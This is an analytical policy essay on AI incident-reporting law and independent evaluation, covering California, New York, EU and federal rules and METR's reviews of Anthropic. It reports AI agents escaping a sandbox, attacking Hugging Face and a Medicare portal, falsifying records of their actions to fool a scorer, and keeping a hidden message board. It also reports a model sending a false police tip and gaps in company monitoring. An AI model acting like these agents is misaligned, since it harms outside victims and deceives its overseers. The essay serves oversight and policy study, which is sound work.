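- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Every kind of critical safety incident except deception requires harm to have occurred, so only a report of deception can warn the state before anyone is harmed.

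Under California's law, developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for the largest of them. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for ignoring it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The two state governments will therefore learn of the same few incidents sooner.

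Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the New York law for using the resources spent on training to decide who must report. They would consider a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer of such a model would probably never see the attack. Matias and Zhang therefore also want reports from other companies in the supply chain, which seems necessary for models that run on other people's machines.

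### The Hugging Face attack under each law

OpenAI's agents evaded the company's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct, but the attack injured nobody, and no one has suggested that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could have had a duty to report the attack only if it counted as deception.

Arnold and Llerena examined this question in July, before the detailed accounts came out. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to complete their task. The later investigation by METR and Redwood made deception much easier to argue, because it found that agents had falsified records of their actions. But the agents did this to fool an automated scorer, and a court would have to decide whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".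 The case would be unusual because OpenAI was not running the check the agents were trying to evade.

The exclusion for evaluations in California's AI law probably would not have covered OpenAI's test. It applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

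Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to show that the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The attack caused limited damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. But about 700 agents attacked a real company without human direction, which few people would have thought likely a year earlier. The law gives no baseline for measuring the increase, so both readings are possible.

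Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned about the falsified records 16 days later, when OpenAI and METR published their reports. Snow's conclusion is still defensible. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible when criminals hack an AI company, but in this case the company's own agents were the attackers.

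Arnold and Llerena point out that the deception test also has a practical flaw, because a company may need a long investigation to find out whether its model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has increased. Reporting is supposed to give officials the information to start such an investigation, so the company should not have to finish one before it reports.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, think it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably would not cover it, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property.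 They link to Bastians and Herbosch's article in support, although that article concludes that this incident was reportable.

The case for reporting is much stronger under the code. The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks, and the agents gained administrator-level access to another company's systems. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

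The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that exception seems meant for planned trials, not escapes. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exemption for the whole incident. If only the unreleased research model had taken part, the same attack might have fallen outside the Act, even though outsiders know least about unreleased models.

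### RubyGems, Medicare and the visa applications

On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

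Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew of the case but had received no formal incident report. The article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, although its headline presents the failure to report as a breach of EU rules. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt that did no damage is hard to fit into the Act's definition. Without injury or evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI, it would not meet California's definition either.

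The more troubling issue is that OpenAI itself holds the logs, judges what they show, and decides whether the law applies. It also filed no EU report about a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and the published facts support that reading.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general enquiries inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

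A month is twice California's reporting deadline and ten times New York's future one, but neither deadline would have applied. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches might cover the portal incident, though the victim was outside the EU. These rules require reports to regulators and emergency authorities, so OpenAI could have complied with all of them without telling Medicare, which most needed to know.

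The visa applications are the mildest of these cases. Anthropic's test model filed them in May and August, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. None of the harms in the EU's definition occurred, and the model did not injure anyone or, as far as is known, deceive Anthropic. But officials had good reason to want to know that a model had submitted applications to a real government process during an exercise.

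### Federal steps since October 2026

The White House had recently created a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, according to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

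Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Developers may report them anyway, because the government showed in June that it could take two of Anthropic's models off the market with a letter.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices for developers who train and test AI agents. The practices include limiting agents' network access, retaining evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as voluntary but the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

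*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contributes to reporting mainly by defining a "control incident" in a way that does not depend on harm. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the operator's means of oversight, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

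| Incident | California's critical safety incident | EU serious incident | Federal control incident (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Officials say no, though deception is arguable | Disputed under the Act, probably yes under the code | Yes |
| RubyGems | No | Unlikely | Depends on disputed facts |
| Medicare portal | No | Arguable under the code | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | No | Probably |

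The federal definition fits these cases much better than the statutes do, but it has problems too. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so developers have to decide which actions are "significant". They also exclude actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. That distinction is useful for research but awkward for reporting, because a company often won't know at first whether its agent acted unprompted or followed an attacker's instructions. A regulator should therefore accept a report before classifying it.

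Another Anthropic case shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that run from discovery. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. It would probably have met a deadline of 15 days from discovery, but the police had been unaware for more than two months. Such a deadline gives developers more time if they look less carefully for incidents, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor for them.

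California could make federal guidance binding. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict and is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would violate California law. The October practices would probably need firm deadlines before they could qualify. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for further work.

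### What companies disclose by choice

Companies have disclosed far more incidents than these laws require. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and published further cases of misaligned behaviour. According to Fortune, it had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Few if any of the 19 would meet California's definition, so a state official who received only mandatory reports would probably have missed nearly all of them.

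Voluntary disclosure is also slow and uneven. Most of OpenAI's cases were at least two and a half months old when the framework appeared. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and only did so when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. KQED had warned in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no incidents.

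Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that discloses a lot attracts more attention than one that discloses little. This gives honest developers a reason to support a legal duty to report incidents that also applies to their competitors. OpenAI opposed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, but since the Hugging Face attack its leaders have called for a stronger SB 53.

### Near misses

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving these laws, the first of which is to make near misses reportable. Accidents are rare, and several near misses may have the same cause as a later accident. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving notes for one another, weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face. If near misses had been reportable, a regulator could have learned of the notes and asked about them before the attack.

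One objection is that nearly anything could count as a near miss. Agents under test constantly try things that do not work, and a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of an incident exists whenever one of them probes a barrier. Near misses are also hard to count. In July, AISI's agents took 19 forbidden actions in ten runs of the same exercise, all within a few days. AISI could have reported these as 19 near misses, ten or one.

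Regulators could limit the number of reports by borrowing a rule from the AI Incident Database, which counts an event as near harm when somebody outside the system has to step in. If a safeguard worked as designed, the developer would only add the event to a running total. One report could also cover all events with the same suspected cause and list how many times each happened. This would hide some detail, but officials could still see from a sharp rise in the total that agents were testing a barrier more often.

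The EU code already requires a provider reporting a serious incident to include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. Under this rule, the authorities learn about these warning signs only after a serious incident has occurred.

### Incidents in testing and internal use

GovAI also wants the law to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers often run their most capable models internally long before releasing them, and with fewer safeguards. They expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. If the law covered mainly released products, governments would receive reports about older and weaker systems.

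Developers can reply that tests are supposed to find failures. If developers had to report every test failure, a cautious lawyer might recommend easier tests. California's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception reasonably addresses this concern. The state has little need for an incident report when a tester asks a model to deceive a monitor and the model does so within the exercise.

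The law could instead require a report when a model's behaviour crosses the boundary of the test or differs seriously from what the testers meant to provoke. The attack on Hugging Face would meet both conditions, and the visa applications would meet at least the first. A failed attempt to escape a sandbox would not qualify if the test was meant to find out whether models can escape.

California requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports because they are cheaper and companies are not tempted to rush an assessment before a release. But they warn that a company may do fewer or weaker assessments if it has to report only when it does one and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. Periodic summaries are also too slow for an incident that is still doing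 damage.

### Mandatory and confidential reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices, including the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, whether harm must have occurred, and whether reporters stay anonymous. It finds that earlier proposals conflict partly because they have different goals. A system for punishing negligence needs names and evidence, while a system for teaching engineers about new kinds of failure mainly needs candid reports.

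In American aviation, operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents. Less serious events have a separate system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report their own mistakes, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it elsewhere.

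AI could have a similar system, but keeping reports anonymous would be harder because only a handful of companies have frontier models, whereas there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots. If a published summary described a thousand agents that had built a secret message board, people in the industry could guess the developer. California's annual summaries, which must be anonymised and aggregated, will have the same problem unless they are very vague.

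Individual employees are a better comparison with pilots. An engineer could report a problem confidentially even if the company had decided that the law did not require a report. SB 53 protects employees who do this only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The disclosure must also concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer who merely thought that the RubyGems case should be public.

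In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown's CSET proposed a hybrid model that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Reporting the worst incidents would be mandatory, near misses could go through a confidential channel, and ordinary people could report harm that no company had noticed. This seems the best structure for AI because the three groups of reporters know different things. For example, the Australian patient whose medical record contained an invented claim about psychedelic mushrooms knew of a failure that the software's developer may never have detected.

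California already lets members of the public file confidential incident reports, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers but may ignore those from the public. Victims may also not know who was responsible. When Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems, it didn't know that OpenAI's agents were behind it. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Without them, victims' reports will often be incomplete.

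### Protection for candid reporters

A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers had known. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that fears this may have its lawyers write a report that discloses only what the law requires.

GovAI proposes that governments try out safe harbours, which would limit the legal consequences of reporting early and openly. However, a company could report serious negligence to escape responsibility for it. The aviation system deals with this by excluding accidents and crimes from protection. An AI version could exclude incidents that injured people or that the company had concealed. It should also leave victims free to sue, since reporting an incident to a regulator does not compensate them for their losses.

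Confidentiality is a milder form of protection. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether the reporting system works. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred, none met the definition or companies failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The summary could help a little by giving the number of reports officials received and rejected.

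### The agency that receives the reports

Broader reporting requirements would give agencies more reports to read, and an agency that receives too many may overlook an important one. A bank lobbyist quoted in GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies* warned Congress that CISA was already "deluged" with unhelpful information about cyber incidents. Banks would prefer to file fewer reports, but the concern is valid.

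Much of an agency's workload depends on how long the reports are. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, and an official needs two hours to assess a short notice and 40 hours to assess a full technical report. If every report is full-length, the agency needs 40,000 hours, or about 22 full-time staff. If it takes short notices first and asks for full reports only on the 50 most worrying incidents, it needs 4,000 hours, or two to three people.

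Arnold and Llerena recommend this two-stage system where detailed reporting would interfere with a company's response to an incident. It also partly answers the objection to reporting near misses, because a short notice takes a company very little work. The system works only if the agency has the technical staff to pick the right 50 and the power to demand more detail. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give agencies investigative powers. They would also let agencies change by regulation what companies must report, since an event that was alarming in 2026 might be well understood two years later.

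The agency also has to be able to act on what it learns. State emergency officials know about earthquakes and wildfires, but they may have less use for evidence about an unreleased model than federal security agencies or AISI would. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal assessments, and note that Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Wider sharing increases the risk of leaks, so companies will want to know in advance who can see their reports.

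### What a report has to contain

California requires only four things in a report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause. A brief report on the Hugging Face attack could have met these requirements without mentioning that many of the agents' tasks were impossible.

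The EU code requires much more. The first report must identify the model, the harm, the people affected and the chain of events, as far as the provider knows them. The provider must later add a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. None of this specifically requires an account of managers' decisions, such as the decision to let the June evaluation continue. The Commission's separate draft form for high-risk systems is so extensive that Latham & Watkins advises companies to keep their documentation up to date in case they need it.

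The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is designed to let countries compare incidents. Several of its 29 criteria describe the system's data, model and task. These help officials find similar cases, but they do not explain why one agent attacked a company while another with the same description did not. CSET's proposed components for mandatory reports include both technical data about the system and the circumstances of the incident, which makes them more useful to an investigator, though they are less specific than the EU code about failed safeguards.

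A regulator could use California's short form as the first notice, the OECD's criteria to sort the notices, and the EU code's questions for the cases it decides to pursue. It would need to add fields to the short form for the model's name and whether the incident is still going on.

Companies can answer the later questions only if they have kept the evidence. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check the fixes and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. None of this would have happened automatically after the Medicare breach, because no rule clearly required OpenAI to file the first report.

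## Who supplies the evidence and what they are allowed to see

A reporting law gives officials the developer's account of what happened, and outside evaluators can provide a second one. Nearly everyone agrees that these evaluators should be independent, but people use "independent" to refer to at least four things: who pays the evaluator, who chooses the questions, who controls access to the models and records, and who decides what the public can read.

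### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator can have some of these kinds of independence but not others. The British government funds AISI, which designs its own tests but needs developers to hand over their models before release. Anthropic did not do this with Mythos 5.1. The security researchers who published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems chose their own question and needed nobody's permission to publish. But they could not search OpenAI's logs, so when the company said it could not confirm the attempts, they could not settle whether the attempts had happened.

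METR saw a great deal of internal data when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

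Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence mainly as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use laptops, offices and internal tools that Anthropic provides, which is a kind of operational dependence.

The terms have changed over time, as a comparison of three arrangements between the two organisations shows.

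| Arrangement | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the Risk Report, published in October | The internal version of the report | Could block publication or redact anything |
| Assessment of AI research, published in November | The private report and extensive other internal data | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; can redact only narrow categories set in advance |

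The terms for the embedded team come from a news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic may redact, among other things, customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

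Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, although it had the most power over that one. It removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, where its formal power was weaker. This is probably because the October review contained little that a competitor could use. Evaluators with deeper access can report more, but they also see more that the company wants to protect.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

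Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July. It supports this with eight narrower claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. The report also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain contexts, but rates them only "somewhat likely" to work against a model that is misaligned in general without anyone knowing.

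Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their only evidence was the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they would probably not have noticed if the company had misdescribed a test. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

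The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

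These judgements are consistent, just as a doctor can agree that a patient is probably healthy and still think the tests were too poor to rule out a serious disease. But the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because capabilities are the part of the argument most likely to change with the next model. Anthropic released two new versions of Mythos in the four months after July, and METR's reason for thinking the risk was low would need rechecking for each.

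### What the public text would have told a regulator

An official who read only Anthropic's public report would have concluded, as METR did, that the risk was low, but would probably have overestimated how much the company's monitoring helped keep it low.

The public report is fairly candid, so a reader could reasonably but wrongly have assumed that Anthropic had held back nothing worse. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that the company had not noticed earlier. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists sections on an instance in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and on a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

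An invented example shows why it matters which reason an official believes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic and a 1% chance of being able to succeed if nobody intervenes. An official who thinks monitoring would miss one attempt in ten puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. Another who has seen the withheld examples might think it would miss half, which gives 1 in 2,000. Both might consider the risk low. But if the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the estimates rise to 1 in 200 and 1 in 40, and the second official has a much stronger case for demanding better monitoring before release.

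The same report's section on automated research allows a more exact comparison between the public and private text. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public text described AI as having sped up the company's research significantly but by less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

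The public statement was true, but it would have been true at 1.2 as well as at 1.97. An official who expected to act at a factor of two would have thought there was time to spare. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

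In its previous Risk Report, published in February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model, but METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

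A regulator should therefore ask evaluators both whether they agree with the developer's conclusion and whether the developer's evidence alone would have convinced them. In February's case, the evaluators agreed with the conclusion, but the developer's evidence alone would not have convinced them. A press release could truthfully have mentioned only the agreement.

### Conditions that change the meaning of a result

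The scholars who called in *Science* for evidence-based policy wanted developers and outside testers to publish their test conditions. Four of these can change what a result means.

**Time.** If a tester needs 40 hours on average to find a certain jailbreak and is equally likely to find it in any hour, a team with 10 hours would miss it 78% of the time and a team with 100 hours 8%. Both could report that they had found nothing. Testing dates also matter because they show which models the testers could have examined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, gives its window as 16 February to 16 March.

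Testers who use only the public product can find a jailbreak, but they usually cannot tell whether the developer's monitors detected it. Reviewers can check a written report's reasoning from the report alone, but they need the underlying records to check its facts. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier risk report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). This practice takes little effort and is useful because a reviewer with both versions can see whether the public one is misleading.

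Access is of limited use to evaluators who don't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team can also use a repeatable test to check the first team's work without the same access.

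An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle, though a fee does not make its findings false. Disclosures of payment should include gifts in kind, such as free use of a model, and say whether the evaluator expects more work from the same company. Even an unpaid evaluator may depend on the developer to invite it back.

If a company hires a single reviewer and can veto publication, the veto mainly makes silence hard to interpret. A favourable review means much the same with or without the veto, because the company would have let it appear either way. When the company hires several reviewers, a veto also makes a favourable review less informative. Suppose a system has a serious problem, and each of three reviewers independently has a 20% chance of missing it. There is a 49% chance that at least one will give the company a clean report to publish, and it can suppress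 the others. A regulator should therefore ask how many reviews a company commissioned, as well as what the published one found.

METR's recent reports open by stating whether the company could redact the text and whether the redactions affected anything important to the conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that no redacted information was important except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they know what it is claiming. Regulators could require the same statement from every evaluator whose work a developer cites.

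### Researchers nobody invited

Many useful findings come from people who have no agreement with the developer. They often have to jailbreak the public product to study misuse, so they risk being sued or losing their account, which can end a study halfway through.

In the United States, the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also concerns only security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who studies whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users.

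A safe harbour would be a promise, made by the developer or by law, that researchers who follow certain rules will not face legal action or lose their accounts. It would have to cover both, because protection from lawsuits alone would do little to help a researcher who can no longer use the model.

Companies have several reasons to be wary of outside researchers. Criminals could pose as researchers when they are caught. A published jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer fixes it, and some jailbreaks are hard to fix. Test traffic resembles real attacks, so it can waste the time of staff who investigate attacks. Companies are less likely to mention that an outside finding can be very expensive. Anthropic lost eighteen days of Fable 5 sales after Amazon's researchers reported a finding.

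The worry about impostors is the weakest of these objections if protection depends on what people do rather than who they claim to be. The rules could require researchers to register their plans in advance, use only their own accounts, and give the developer time to respond before they publish. Someone who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital would break these rules and get no protection. The worry about publication is more serious, because a fixed delay would only deal with flaws that the developer can repair. For other flaws, researchers might have to describe the problem publicly and keep the working method private.

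Protection should also not extend beyond the developer's own systems. When agents that Trajectory Labs was testing attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website, Epoch was the party at risk, and no AI developer could have consented on its behalf.

If developers decide which researchers qualify for a safe harbour, they can turn away their harshest critics and regain the control over access that the safe harbour is supposed to weaken. A university or a public agency could decide instead. Developers would then have to tolerate some tests they consider pointless, which seems reasonable in exchange for findings they did not arrange.

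### What reaches American agencies

Evidence reaches the government through public comments as well as evaluators' reports. When a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a docket, a public file where anyone can submit comments. It must by law consider comments on a proposed rule before making the rule final. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer, a danger known as information capture.

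*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study from the University of Washington, looked for signs of this. The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI at ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates, attachments and 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract each comment's citations and checked the results against about a hundred documents they had annotated by hand. The model's precision and recall for the citations themselves were mostly between 80% and 90%.

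Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length. Their model implies the following numbers for a comment of typical length.

| Who commented | Expected citations | Compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.4 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
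| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did. Some companies may leave formal arguments to their associations, so the figures for businesses probably understate what industry as a whole submits.

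Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, meaning papers that had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. All types of commenters cited preprints at similar rates after the researchers adjusted for comment length and differences between organisations. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the distinct preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Ignoring preprints would exclude much of the newest research on AI, but agencies that accept them need staff who can identify unreliable work.

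Over half of the organisations cited their own work at least once. The 5% of commenters who did so most often, 38 in all, made 54.8% of the self-citations. Thirteen of these commenters were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. An official who sees the same institute's reports cited in many dockets should therefore check who submitted the comments citing them, whatever kind of organisation it is.

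The researchers conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. The data support this conclusion better than some of the paper's other claims. The paper calls the low number of citations "clear evidence" that businesses act as advocates for a particular policy, but the researchers did not examine how anyone used a citation. The paper also states that businesses most often refer to their own research, but in its follow-up analysis, 40.3% of the works that universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Businesses' self-citations were more often to preprints (64.1%, against 38.5% for universities), but the business figure comes from only 117 self-citations.

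A count of citations also does not measure their quality. A developer that describes an unpublished failure from its own logs may cite no sources and still give an agency more information than a long bibliography would, although the agency could not check it. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying and congressional testimony, which the study does not cover.

The study also cannot show whether agencies used the evidence, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation that could be compared with the comments. The paper cites Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love suggests that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule against legal challenge, so an agency may cite a well-sourced comment that did not influence its decision.

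### Goodwill and the small circle of evaluators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms for the embedded team. Anthropic made a real improvement by giving up its veto over publication, but it still decides whether the arrangement continues.

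Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison omits the most important feature of bank examination, that examiners work for the regulator and a bank cannot remove them when it dislikes their findings. METR has acknowledged that concern about being invited back affected some of its drafting on the Hugging Face attack.

Voluntary access has still produced evidence that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they noticed a set that their first search for unauthorised access had missed. That set, which METR had not yet read any of, contained the fourth of the company's four incidents. The company looked again because it had to hand over the files.

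Critics also worry that evaluators and AI company employees belong to the same small social circle. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

Evaluators may also be biased towards finding danger. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in a personal essay that the risk of losing control of AI will probably require common standards enforced across the industry (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A developer or a sceptical official might suspect that people with such views look harder for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. METR's October review does not fit either bias well,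 because METR called the report far from adequate but agreed that the risk was low. However, this is only one review, of a risk that both sides thought was small, and an evaluator would face much more pressure if its finding could stop a release.

To deal with bias of either kind, Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether the conclusions follow and which evaluators are any good. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to accept the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Competitors could also learn which safety practices work. This is a good standard, but METR's November assessment shows how easily a developer can prevent an evaluator from meeting it. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could not check most of the evidence that had mattered to METR.

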